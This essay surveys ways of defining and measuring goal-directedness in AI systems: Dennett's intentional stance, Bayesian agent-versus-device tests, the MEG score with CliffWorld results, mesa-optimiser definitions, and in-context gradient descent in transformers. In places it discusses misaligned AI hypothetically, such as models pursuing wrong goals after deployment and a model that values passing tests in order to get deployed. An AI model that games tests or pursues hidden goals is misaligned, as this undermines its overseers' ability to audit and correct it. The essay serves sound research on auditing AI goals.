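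The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting a system's behaviour in *True Believers* (1981). Someone who takes the physical stance applies the laws of physics to what the system is made of. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the system will do what it was designed to do, which is how people can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to want and what it ought to believe in its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

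For Dennett, any system that this method predicts reliably has beliefs and desires in the full sense, provided the method adds predictive power. This excludes a lectern, even though it behaves exactly like a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put, and made up the beliefs and desires to match. The bottle cap fails for the same reason. The chess program passes because a typical position allows very many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are worth considering, and asking what would help it win is often the only practical way to find those few.

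In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) considers the stance increasingly useful for understanding AI agents. For example, when an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

### Filan's objection and the Game of Life

Filan objects that a definition of this kind fails once someone can use the source code to compute what the system will do. The chess program would then count as an optimiser to its opponent but not to a person who works through its code line by line.

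Dennett discusses an extreme version of this worry, which he credits to Robert Nozick. In it, Martians can predict every human movement from physics alone, much as an engineer can predict a thermostat. Dennett argues that they would still miss something real. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move while ordering 500 shares of General Motors. But they would not see what those movements have in common with countless others, even by other people, that would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

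In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett uses the Game of Life to make the reply more exact. One rule fixes the whole future of the board. A cell with exactly three live neighbours is live at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell is dead. Anyone can predict any pattern by applying this rule. Yet a large enough pattern can work as a computer, and that computer could play chess against itself. One estimate puts a self-copying machine of this kind at about 10 trillion cells. To find its next chess move from the rule alone, an observer would have to update trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. An observer who recognises a chess player can look for white's best move instead, and this shortcut works just as well for someone who knows the rule.

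Dennett's general criterion is that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list, whether or not anyone has found that description. A picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits to list. If it shows five black squares and a few stray dots, describing the squares and listing the stray dots takes far fewer bits. On this criterion, a goal is still real after someone reads the system's source code, because it still summarises the behaviour.

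The reply is weaker for short programs than for large neural networks. The update rule of gradient descent fits on one line, so the description "it lowers the error" is hardly any shorter than the rule itself and predicts much less.

Two observers may also find different real patterns in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones and Brown bet on the next dot in a sequence. Jones uses a simple pattern that often fails, while Brown uses a complicated one that rarely does. Both beat chance and get rich, and there may be no reason to say that only one is right. An auditor could face the same choice between a simple goal that roughly predicts a model's behaviour and a complicated one that predicts it more closely.

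*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a 2021 summary of Dennett for readers in AI safety, concludes that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent, only about how well the intentional stance predicts it from a given observer's point of view. In a comment on it, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected that this is not enough for AI safety. People worry that an AI system will do something new and harmful once it is in use, and they explain this by saying that it will pursue the wrong goal. If "pursues a goal" only means that the goal predicts the system's behaviour, this explanation is empty, because it gives no reason why the goal should keep predicting the behaviour in situations nobody has observed.

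### Weighing "agent" against "device"

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the stances into rival hypotheses. A "device" is a system that one describes directly by its outputs for each input, and an "agent" is one that one describes by the function it optimises. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that a system is an agent, given its behaviour h:

P(agent | h) = P(h | agent) P(agent) / [P(h | agent) P(agent) + P(h | device) P(device)]

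They illustrated the method with the paths of an object on a small grid. Their agents take the best action most of the time and a random one otherwise, and objectives with shorter descriptions have higher prior probability.

Suppose, with made-up figures, that an object takes ten steps to the right and stops at a marked square. If an agent takes the best of four directions 92.5% of the time, an agent whose goal is this square would take all ten steps with probability 0.46. If 100 goals were equally likely beforehand and only this one fits the path, the agent hypothesis gives the path a probability of 0.0046. If "always go right" is one of 100 equally likely devices, the device hypothesis gives it a probability of 0.01. If agents and devices were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the object is an agent is now only 31%.

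Then the object starts from below the square and takes ten steps up to it. The same goal explains both paths, with a probability of 0.0021. A device now needs a separate instruction for each starting point. If one device in 10,000 has the right pair of instructions, the probability that the object is an agent rises to 95%.

The answer depends on the probabilities chosen beforehand, so Orseau and colleagues call it subjective. It also depends on how agents are assumed to make mistakes. An agent that occasionally acts at random is as likely to step off a cliff as to take a slightly longer path, but competent systems don't usually make mistakes this way.

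### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, Matt MacDermott and three colleagues define maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better a goal predicts a policy than random guessing does. MEG uses a different model of mistakes, derived from the principle of maximum entropy.

This calculation requires knowing what behaviour a goal predicts. MacDermott and colleagues make a separate prediction for each level of success, because a single mistake would refute the prediction that the system always takes the best action. For every average utility that some policy could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it. They measure randomness by entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. This choice assumes the level of success and as little as possible about anything else.

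For a single decision, this policy chooses action d in situation s with probability

π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | d′, s]), summed over all actions d′

U is the utility function, and β measures how reliably the system pursues it. If β is 0, all actions are equally likely. As β grows, the best action becomes almost certain, and mistakes that lose a lot of utility become rarer than those that lose a little.

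The score of a policy π is then

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ ( log π_β(D | s) − log(1/n_D) ) ], summed over the decisions D

where n_D is the number of actions available at decision D, and E_π is the average over what the system really does. The first logarithm is high if the goal gave a high probability to the action that the system took. The second does the same for a random guess.

In the main example, a mouse in the middle of a row sees cheese on the left or right, and moves towards it with probability 0.8. Utility is +1 with the cheese and −1 without. The policy that predicts the mouse best also moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. This requires e^β/(e^β + e^−β) = 0.8, so β = log 2. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log ½ = −0.69 for a random guess. The difference is 0.19 nats. A nat is like a bit but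 uses natural logarithms, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

| Chance of moving towards the cheese | MEG for "get the cheese" |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The score is the average evidence that one run gives for the goal over random movement. With a score of 0.19, each run typically multiplies the odds by about 1.2, and ten runs multiply them by about 7. A longer task with more options has a higher maximum score because one run can give more evidence. So an auditor can't conclude that a system scoring 5 nats on a long task is more goal-directed than one scoring 0.69 nats on a single choice.

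### Scale, influence and means to an end

Doubling all the utilities leaves the score unchanged, because halving β then gives the same policy. An older method fits a goal to behaviour with a similar formula but keeps β fixed, so its result depends on the scale of the utilities. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, the older method would give an average log-probability of −0.13 with the original utilities and −0.018 with doubled ones, so the mouse would appear more goal-directed even though only the units had changed.

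A system scores zero for any goal whose outcome it can't influence. If all policies achieve the same average utility, the most random of them picks every action uniformly at random, so the goal predicts the system's behaviour no better than a random guess. For example, the mouse scores zero for wanting rain, whatever it does.

Auditors often have no particular goal in mind, in which case they can choose some target variables, such as where the mouse ends up or which files exist, and take the highest score that any utility function of those variables achieves. If a system follows instructions, the targets have to include the instruction. Consider a robot that goes left when told "left" and right when told "right", and hears each half the time. If the only target is its final position, it scores 0, because it has no constant preference for either side. If the instruction is also a target, it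 scores the maximum of 0.69.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove a theorem about what they call pseudo-terminal goals, which are means that look like ends. If a system's choices affect a later outcome T only through an earlier state S, its score for S is at least as high as its score for T. The proof converts any utility function over T into one over S by giving each possible S the average utility of the outcomes that follow it. For example, if a model has a 90% chance of deployment when it passes a test and a 10% chance when it fails, a model that values only deployment will behave exactly like one that values a pass at 0.9 and a fail at 0.1.

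An auditor can therefore find evidence of a distant goal without waiting for the outcome. However, the auditor cannot use the score to tell ends from means. Kenton and colleagues try to distinguish them by cutting a state off from its effects.

The liver example shows how serious that drawback is. The goal "keep the owner alive" probably scores high on MEG, as it may on Kosoy's criterion. But if the liver affects the bank balance only by keeping its owner alive, "raise the bank balance" gets exactly the same score, because the expected balance rises in step with the chance of survival.

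### Computing the score

When a task has many steps, the value of an action depends on what the system will do afterwards. MacDermott and colleagues handle this in a Markov decision process by working backwards from the last step:

Q_t(d | s) = E[ U_t + (1/β) log Σ exp(β · Q_{t+1}(d′ | s′)) ], summed over the next actions d′

Q_t(d | s) is the value of action d in state s at step t, and s′ is the state that follows. The term with the logarithm comes close to the value of the best next action when β is large, and gives more weight to the other actions when β is small. For a known utility function, the algorithm runs as follows:

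1. Choose a starting value for β.
2. Calculate Q for every step, from the last to the first, and turn the values into action probabilities with the same formula as for a single decision.
3. Compare the average utility that the real system achieves with the average utility of this model policy.
4. Raise β if the real system does better, lower it if the system does worse, and go back to step 2 until the two match.
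5. Calculate how much better the model policy predicts the system's actions than a random guess does.

Predictive accuracy has only one peak as β varies, so the search for the best β can't stop at the wrong value. If the system is perfectly optimal, β grows without limit, but the score still approaches the correct figure.

When the utility function is unknown, a neural network supplies the utilities, and each round also adjusts the network's parameters. Roughly, this adjustment raises the utility of states that the real system visits more often than the model policy does. The search can stop before it finds the best parameters, so the result is only a lower bound on the true score.

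### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tried both algorithms in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but the top row between them is a cliff. In 30% of moves, wind also pushes the agent up one square. The goal square is worth +10, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1.

One experiment used policies that took the best action except for a fixed share of random moves. The more random moves a policy made, the less goal-directed it appeared. The goal-directedness score for the game's actual reward fell from 2.4 with 10% random moves to 0.20 with 50%. When the algorithm could look for any utility function over the squares, the score fell from 26.1 to 2.9.

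The other experiment used optimal policies and made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four.

| Goal squares | Score for the actual reward | Score with the utility function unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual reward fell by about half, although it rose slightly at the last step. More policies do well on an easy task, so doing well is weaker evidence that a policy aims to do so. The score with an unknown utility function stayed high because the optimal policies kept heading for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the same moves, and fewer policies do well on it, so doing well is stronger evidence that a policy aims to do so.

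In the row for one goal square, the search for an unknown utility function should have scored at least as high as the actual reward, provided that the neural network could represent that reward. The search reached 34.3 and the actual reward 37.8, so the search probably missed the best utility function even in this tiny world.

The two experiments together also suggest that the score depends on the kind of mistakes a system makes. With one goal square, making one move in ten random reduced the score for the actual reward from 37.8 to 2.4. A likely reason is that in MEG's model of goal-directed behaviour, mistakes that lose more reward are rarer, whereas these policies moved at random next to the cliff as often as anywhere else. A system that usually heads for its goal can therefore get a low score if its mistakes don't fit that pattern.

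### When the score misleads

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, 0.69, as one that always runs towards it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that neither result looks like an accident. They also mention a simple correction, making the score negative whenever a policy does worse than random, but this would give the Go player with Shin Jinseo standing behind them a negative score for winning.

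The choice of target variables can determine the MEG score. If a system's own actions are among the targets, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. MEG avoids this made-to-fit objective by excluding actions from the targets instead of penalising long descriptions. A language model's actions are the words it writes, so an auditor has to use effects of the text as targets, such as a change in a file or in a user's opinion. If the auditor picks the wrong effects, a strongly goal-directed model can score close to zero.

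Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores. Suppose a building has one room with cheese and another where nothing can happen. Two mice would behave identically in either room, but at the entrance one turns left, towards the cheese, and the other turns right. The mouse that turns left has many chances to show that it wants cheese, while the other has none. MEG covers only the situations a system gets into, and MacDermott and colleagues leave combining it with deliberate changes to the surroundings for future work.

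An auditor can use recorded runs to represent the system's behaviour, but also has to run other policies in the same environment to find out what behaviour a goal would predict. This is possible in a simulated game but rarely in a company's live systems, and the calculation may need too much computing power for large tasks.

### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard test MEG with several variations on the mouse example. In one, the grid contains no cheese, so every way of moving is equally good for getting it. They argue that a mouse wandering at random is then indistinguishable from one pursuing cheese as well as it can. In another, a stone that can't move replaces the mouse.

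MEG gives a score of zero for anything a system can't influence, which covers both cases, as Rajcic and Søgaard partly acknowledge. They reply that in a grid without cheese, zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards cheese. That is true, but it only means that no behaviour there provides evidence on MEG's scale.

The case does show a real gap, though, because MEG measures what the mouse's moves achieve, not what the mouse expects them to achieve. A mouse that searches every corner of a grid with no cheese seems to want cheese, but it scores zero. MEG would also misjudge Alice, who presses a button because she believes it creates paintings, when it actually destroys them. For the mouse, an auditor can put cheese in the grid and repeat the test.

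In a third variation, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. If ending up in the black hole has the same utility for every choice, no policy does better than any other, so the score is zero however one draws the causal graph. Rajcic and Søgaard think that the verdict does depend on the graph, since the mouse's choices lead through different states. But a mouse that always goes left could get a positive score only if the auditor included its route among the targets, and that would test for a different goal.

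A harder problem is granularity, or how specific a goal is. The mouse might want one particular piece of cheese or any cheese, and a similar ambiguity arises in CliffWorld. The policy trained for four goal squares scored 18.9 for its training reward, but 35.4 for a narrower utility function found by the search. The narrower goal has a higher MEG because it predicts more of the behaviour, although the policy was trained on the wider one. An auditor could test which description is more accurate by blocking the nearest goal squares and seeing whether the agent goes to the others.

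*Measuring Goal-Directedness* also considers a grid with two mice. If each mouse's best move depends on what the other does, the causal graph contains a loop, and MEG's method no longer applies directly. Methods from game theory can handle such loops, but they need assumptions about whether the mice cooperate, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An auditor could fix the second mouse's behaviour and treat it as part of the environment, but the result would then hold only for that behaviour. This is a serious limitation for auditing a chatbot whose users react to what it writes.

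Because of these problems, Rajcic and Søgaard think nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They point out that, on Dennett's own account, several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts well. They would rather watch how AI agents behave in realistic simulations than try to measure goals, but they accept that existing measures may be useful if people state the assumptions behind them.

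Their argument shows that a score means little unless one names the goal, the variables and the environment. Once these are fixed, though, the score isn't a matter of opinion, and two auditors who compute MEG for the same mouse, cheese and grid will both get 0.19. Dennett similarly holds that people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that how well it works is an objective fact.

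### Goals and irrationality

A goal predicts behaviour only when combined with an assumption about how competently the system pursues it. Suppose again that a mouse goes to the cheese in 80% of runs. It may like cheese and sometimes make mistakes. It may hate cheese and usually act against that preference. Or it may want nothing and have a habit of moving towards yellow things, with some random variation. Under all three explanations, the mouse has an 80% chance of going to the cheese in each run.

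In MEG's formula, explaining behaviour by a love of cheese or by a hatred of it can give the same policy, because changing the signs of both the utility function and β leaves every probability unchanged. Minimisers and maximisers therefore get the same score.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the general problem. In the mouse's case, "does what is worst for its goal" is about as short as "does what is best for its goal", so reversing both the goal and the competence makes the explanation hardly any longer.

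Even if two explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, an auditor has a reason to care which is true, because systems change. If developers improve the mouse's reasoning so that it makes fewer mistakes, it will get more cheese if it loves cheese and less if it hates cheese. An auditor who had measured only the original behaviour could not tell which to expect.

Dennett's method avoids the problem by assuming perfect rationality and revising this downwards only where the behaviour requires it, so it never considers a mouse that systematically defeats its own purposes. Dennett also expected radically different interpretations to be a negligible problem in practice for complex systems. A thermostat's controls could instead regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so its simple states could just as well be about those. A system with many senses and varied behaviour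 fits far fewer situations, which narrows down what its beliefs and desires could be about. But one can reverse the goal and competence attributed to any system, however complex, so only an assumption about rationality can exclude that interpretation.

### What a known goal leaves open

Beliefs cause a similar difficulty, which an auditor who already knows the goal can partly avoid. Levine illustrates a theorem of Richens and Everitt with an agent that chooses between two treatments. In a simplified version, treatment A cures everyone if a hidden variable is 1 and no one if it is 0, while treatment B cures a fixed share of patients. The experimenter tells the agent the probability α that the variable is 1, and raises α until the agent switches from B to A. If the agent cares only about cures and switches at α = 0.3, it must expect B to cure 30% of patients.

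By repeating this trick with many changes to the environment, an experimenter can reconstruct the causes and probabilities that matter for the agent's utility. Apart from rare coincidences, the reconstruction is exact if the agent always responds optimally, and it is approximate if the agent's responses are close to optimal. The theorem doesn't establish how the agent represents this knowledge, or whether it does so explicitly.

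The calculation fails if the goal is unknown. Suppose the agent also dislikes treatment A's side effects as much as it would dislike losing a 20% chance of a cure. The same switch at α = 0.3 would then mean that it expects B to cure only 10% of patients. Levine notes that nobody can recover both a system's goal and its model of the world from its behaviour without further assumptions, even in principle.

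Even a rational system with a known goal may be unpredictable in new conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), by Bellot and colleagues, gives bounds on what an auditor can predict when someone sets part of the environment to a particular value. They call a system weakly predictable if the auditor can rule out at least one decision. The auditor can do this when some alternative would look better to the system under every model of the world that fits the data.

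Suppose a robot has worked in a greenhouse where the heating was on 60% of the time, and the auditor wants to know what it will do if the heating is always on. While the heating was on, watering the plants earned an average utility of 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, and pruning them earned 0.2. The data don't show what either would have earned if someone had forced the heating on during the other 40% of the time, and the robot's own model could contain any value from 0 to 1 for either.

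At worst, watering would have earned nothing in those periods, for an average of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. At best, pruning would have earned the full 1, for an average of 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.52. Watering still has the higher average, so the auditor can be sure that a robot with this goal won't prune. If the heating had been on only half the time, the averages would be 0.45 for watering and 0.60 for pruning, and the auditor could no longer rule out either action.

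Watching the robot for longer under the old conditions would not help, because the uncertainty comes from what was never observed under them. The auditor would have to force the heating on and watch what the robot does, or examine its internals to find out what it expects to happen.

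## Definitions that look for a search process inside the system

All the definitions discussed so far depend on what a system does or would do, so an auditor could in principle apply them without looking inside it. Hubinger and colleagues instead define an optimiser by how it computes its output. Under their definition, it searches internally through possible outputs, plans, policies or strategies, "looking for those elements that score high according to some objective function", and explicitly represents that function.

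The definition breaks down into four parts:

1. There are candidates, such as the legal moves in a game.
2. The system contains an objective that determines what makes a candidate good.
3. It evaluates candidates by this objective.
4. Its selection depends on the evaluation, so a different evaluation would have led to a different choice.

These definitions treat optimisation as a property of the algorithm a system runs, not of its behaviour. The bottle cap and the liver are not optimisers, because neither compares alternatives. The Go player with Shin Jinseo standing behind them is an optimiser, because they imagine moves and pick the most promising. Alice considers pressing a button, expects it to create more paintings, and presses it. On this view, her objective is to create paintings, even though the button destroys them.

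Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the *mesa-objective*, which the search itself uses, from the *behavioural objective*, which an observer would infer from the system's behaviour. A system that does not search, such as a brick, has only a behavioural objective. They assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but concede in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for the dangerous kind of optimisation.

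### Two programs that play identical tic-tac-toe

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to prove that no behavioural test can replace this definition. Consider a program that uses minimax, a standard search method for two-player games. It scores finished games as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and works backwards from there:

V(s) = max V(s′), if it is the program's turn in position s

V(s) = min V(s′), if it is the opponent's turn

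Here s′ is any position reachable from s in one move. The program makes the move that leads to the highest value, and if several moves tie, it picks the one that comes first in a fixed list.

Suppose the program plays X and has the two top corners and the middle of the bottom row. Its opponent has the centre, the middle of the top row and the middle of the left column. Three squares are empty.

| Candidate move | Opponent's best reply | Result | Value |
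|---|---|---|---|
| Middle right | Bottom right | Draw | 0 |
| Bottom left | Middle right | Loss | −1 |
| Bottom right | Middle right | Loss | −1 |

The program plays middle right. It meets all four parts of the definition: the empty squares are the candidates, the scores for finished games are the objective, the calculation of V is the evaluation, and the move depends on the result.

Suppose someone runs this program on all 4,520 positions in which a player still has to move, and stores the answers in a table. A second program looks up the current position and makes the stored move. It compares nothing and contains no scores, so it isn't an optimiser. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues state in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* that a model which learns a separate output for every input can never be an optimiser.

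A tester who sees only the moves and uses the same procedure on both programs will get the same answer in the first position, choose the same second position, get the same answer again, and so on to the end. Any verdict based on the moves will therefore be the same for both programs. Since only the program that searches is an optimiser under this definition, no behavioural test that records only tic-tac-toe moves can decide whether a system meets it. Timing the moves might help, because looking up a move is quicker than searching for one, but adding a delay to the table would hide the difference.

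### Where the difference matters

The two programs are equally safe in ordinary tic-tac-toe but differ when the conditions change. The table has no entries for a four-by-four board, while a minimax program that takes board size as an input can start playing immediately. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, a programmer only has to swap two scores in the minimax program but has to recompute the table.

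This flexibility also makes mistakes in the objective more serious. A wrong entry in the table affects only one position, but if someone swaps the scores for winning and losing in the minimax program, it will play skilfully to lose from every position, on boards of every size.

Limited memory favours search, while limited time favours looking up moves in a stored table. There are 19,683 ways to fill a three-by-three board with crosses, noughts and blanks (many of them impossible in play), but about 43 million for a four-by-four board, so tables soon become too large. Search needs little memory but has to repeat its work at every move. From an empty three-by-three board, a simple minimax program looks through all 255,168 possible games. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect training that favours short programs to favour mesa-optimisers, and training that penalises long running times to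 work against them. A list of every turn in a large maze is long, while a general method for finding paths is short, so training that strongly favours short programs might produce a network that can solve any maze, even if it had seen only one.

In an interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast, Evan Hubinger argues that a definition should look inside the system because a model that searches and a model that follows rules of thumb may behave identically in training but very differently afterwards. In his example, which resembles CoinRun, a model trains on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, then enters larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. But a model that doesn't search could also go to the arrow instead of the exit, by following walls until it sees something green.

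Search also doesn't guarantee good performance in new conditions. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* points out that search works only if the system can correctly identify its options, their consequences and the value of those consequences. The minimax program would keep choosing moves to get three in a row if the rules changed and nobody updated the program.

The same commenter doubted that difficult tasks require search at all, and expected that a large enough collection of rules of thumb could reach any level of performance. Another commenter replied with a game based on SHA-256, a standard function that turns any text into a seemingly random string of 256 bits. In one version, the player starts with a random string and, ten times in a row, adds an A or a B and replaces the result with its hash. The player wins if the first bit of the final string is 1. Guessing wins half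 the time. A player who can compute the function can test sequences of ten letters until one wins, which takes two attempts on average. No rule of thumb seems likely to help, and a table would need entries for every starting string. The first commenter conceded the point and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but could not define them.

Chess is a more practical test. DeepMind's AlphaZero combines a trained network with a tree search that its programmers wrote. In the same discussion, one of the authors estimated that the network would play at about International Master level without the tree search, and suspected that it was already doing some search internally, which its moves alone could not confirm or rule out.

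### The lander that looks for red

Matthew Barnett argues in *Malign generalization without internal search* that a system can competently do the wrong thing without meeting the definition. The example is a simulated spacecraft that earns a reward for touching down on a landing pad. Two flags mark the pad, but in training it is also always red. The craft might learn these rules:

| Position of the red ground | Left thruster | Right thruster |
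|---|---|---|
| To the left | 45% | 50% |
| To the right | 50% | 45% |
| Directly below | 35% | 35% |

If the real pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, the craft will steer into the crater. It never compares possible actions, and no part of it stores the objective "land on red". One could equally well describe it as having the wrong goal or as being mistaken about where the pad is.

Barnett then extends the idea to more capable agents. An outer set of rules could recognise the situation and call powerful subroutines, for instance to prove a theorem or find the fastest route to Paris. Some subroutines might search, but the failure could still come from the outer rules, and an auditor who looked only for an objective inside a search would miss it.

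Hubinger replied in the comments that such an agent is an optimiser whose objective depends on the situation. A fixed set of conditions should be fairly easy for an auditor to read, because most of the difficult computation would still happen in the search. Hubinger was more worried about an objective that changes in response to the system's own optimisation, as human goals seem to. Barnett objected that an objective full of special cases explains nothing, and compared it to saying that a calculator maximises the probability of whatever its source code makes it output.

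Hubinger's reply works fairly well for the agent that plans routes, because each subroutine has a goal that an auditor could look for. It doesn't work for the lander, because an auditor could only give it an objective by making one up to fit its rules. Hubinger also thought, though with some uncertainty, that a system needs search to become capable enough to pose a serious risk. If that is right, the lander is still an exception, but systems like it would not pose a serious risk.

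### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski argues that people use "optimiser" for two different things. A selection process, such as gradient descent, can try many options, get feedback on each and output the best. A control process acts in the world and gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can't fly several routes and then choose the one that hit the target. Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers only selection.

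Two heating controllers can choose the same setting even though only one is an optimiser under the definition. Suppose a room is at 17°C, the target is 20°C, and each unit of heating adds half a degree. The first controller predicts the temperature for every setting from 0 to 10 and picks the one that comes closest to the target. The second divides the missing three degrees by 0.5. Both choose 6, and both contain the same target and the same model of the room, but only the first searches through possible settings. Demski suggests that guided missiles may resemble the second controller, with an explicit target and a simple model of the world but a formula in place of a search.

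Plants are even further from meeting such a definition. They achieve complicated results in changing surroundings, but no part of a plant seems to represent a target. A trained network might similarly have learned habits that produce the results a search would, because training has already tested alternatives and kept what scored well.

Optimisation is harder to measure in control than in selection. In selection, the options and their scores are available, so we can compare the chosen option with a random one. In control, we have to imagine what else might have happened, which brings back the problem of choosing a baseline.

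A system can also combine selection and control. A chess program is a controller because each move in a real game counts, but it chooses its moves by selection. Demski judges its selection by how well it chooses within its own model of the game, and its control by how well it does in the real game. A program with an excellent search but a faulty model could do well at selection and badly at control.

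Demski tries several ways to define the boundary between selection and control and finds exceptions to each. Accurate feedback doesn't define selection, because gradient descent often works with imperfect feedback and a thermostat, which is a controller, could have a perfect thermometer. Evolution is an exception to the idea that only the final result matters in selection while every step matters in control. It is a clear case of selection, but it looks more like a process in which every step matters. Demski ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system, and admits to still being somewhat confused.

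### Whether humans qualify

Hubinger and colleagues use humans as their main example of mesa-optimisers, because evolution selected human brains for spreading genes but people pursue other things. Humans may not fit the definition, though, which requires a search guided by an explicit objective. Someone who lists several flats and compares their rents is searching in this way, but people do much of their walking, talking and eating without any such comparison. It is also unclear whether any part of the brain stores a function that ranks outcomes.

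In the 2026 post *On Goal-Models*, Ngo suggests thinking of a goal as a model of how the world should be, similar to an agent's model of how the world is, rather than as a utility function. Ngo calls the idea "fairly inchoate" and also considers whether the outermost loop of human decision-making might be a control process.

If humans fall outside the definition, a system can clearly be both capable and dangerous without meeting it. One could reply that people do search when the stakes are high, for example when they plan a robbery or a war. But even then, they rarely go through complete plans one by one. NicholasKees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, describe two ways in which people make a search manageable:

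- **They compress the options.** Chess masters remember a familiar group of pawns as a single unit, an advantage that disappears when the pieces stand at random.
- **They search through constraints.** A chess player may look for threats that any good plan has to deal with. Someone planning a long journey knows that they will probably need a flight before they have settled the details.

The definition can cover this if "candidates" includes threats and partial plans. But it is then harder to check, because an auditor who looks only for representations of complete moves could miss the search.

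### Gradient descent inside a transformer

The definition also seems to include systems that nobody would suspect of having goals. The best-studied case involves transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer can often continue a pattern after seeing a few examples in its input, without any change to its weights. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), propose that it does this by running an optimisation algorithm during its forward pass, the computation that turns its input into output.

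According to their hypothesis, the network builds a small temporary model of the sequence it is reading. This model has parameters Φ, and the network adjusts them step by step to reduce the temporary model's error L on the sequence so far:

Φ ← Φ − η∇L(Φ)

This is the same rule that trains the network, but here nobody programmed it in, and it works on temporary values that exist only while the network processes that input.

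Take the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, and suppose that the temporary model predicts each number by multiplying the previous one by w. Its error is

L(w) = ½[(2 − w)² + (4 − 2w)² + (8 − 4w)²]

With w starting at 0 and a step size of 0.04, the first step gives w = 1.68 and a prediction of 13.4 for the next number. The second gives w = 1.95 and a prediction of 15.6, and the third gives w = 1.99 and a prediction of 15.9. The correct answer is 16.

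A transformer can carry out such a step with *attention*, the operation by which it combines information from different places in its input. In a simplified form, attention compares the current item with each earlier one and adds up information from the earlier items, weighted by how well they match. For the first step above, the prediction is

0.04 × [2 × (1 × 8) + 4 × (2 × 8) + 8 × (4 × 8)] = 13.44

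Each product in round brackets compares an earlier number with the current number, 8, and the factor in front is the number that came right after that earlier number. So if an earlier layer has paired each number with the one after it, one layer of simplified attention can perform a step of gradient descent.

Training doesn't necessarily make a transformer do this, even though it can. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) reports strong evidence that it does for attention-only transformers trained on simple regression tasks, which involve fitting a formula to data. Deeper networks learned an accelerated version of gradient descent. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues instead that transformers learn a second-order method, which uses both the slope of the error and how that slope changes. Either method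 would be a form of optimisation, so the dispute matters little for the definition. It matters more that much of the evidence comes from small, artificial problems. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) notes that it is hard even to state mathematically what learning gradient descent for general functions would mean.

Gradient descent counts as an optimiser under the definition, so a transformer that runs it on a temporary model is a mesa-optimiser. Von Oswald and colleagues call this "mesa-optimization". But the transformer's inner objective is only to reduce prediction error on the current sequence. The network doesn't act to make later text easier to predict, and it keeps nothing once the sequence ends. An auditor who reported that such a network "pursues a goal of its own" would badly mislead the developer.

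An image classifier raises a similar problem. It scores each possible label and outputs the one with the highest score, so it has candidates, an evaluation and a selection. Hubinger and colleagues say that classifiers are generally not optimisers, but to exclude this one they would have to explain why its scores don't amount to an objective.

On AXRP, Hubinger describes the criterion that a search uses as "an objective of sorts" and says that what matters is whether we like that criterion. This suggests a reasonable answer to the objection that the definition is too broad, namely that the transformer does optimise for something, but something harmless. Finding a search would then be only the start of an audit. The definition would still be a poor warning sign if many ordinary networks met it.

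### Proposed repairs

Barnett proposes that auditors look for harmful generalisation of any kind, treating search with the wrong objective as a special case rather than the central problem. This covers the lander but doesn't tell auditors what to look for inside a network.

A graded definition would measure how much a system relies on search, rather than whether it searches at all. NicholasKees and janus ask where a system's bits of optimisation come from. Suppose there are 1,024 possible plans, so choosing one takes 10 bits. If a system's habits narrow the plans down to eight, and it then compares those eight by their predicted results, 7 of the bits come from habit and 3 from comparison. The tic-tac-toe table gets no bits from comparison while it plays. Most human decisions would probably fall in between. The figures depend on how one counts the possible plans, but the share from comparison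 is closer than the total to what Hubinger and colleagues mean by optimisation.

For systems that don't search, Demski imagines a measure of "control power". A bottle cap would score very low on it, and systems that set up complicated feedback loops would score high, but Demski's post doesn't give a formula for it.

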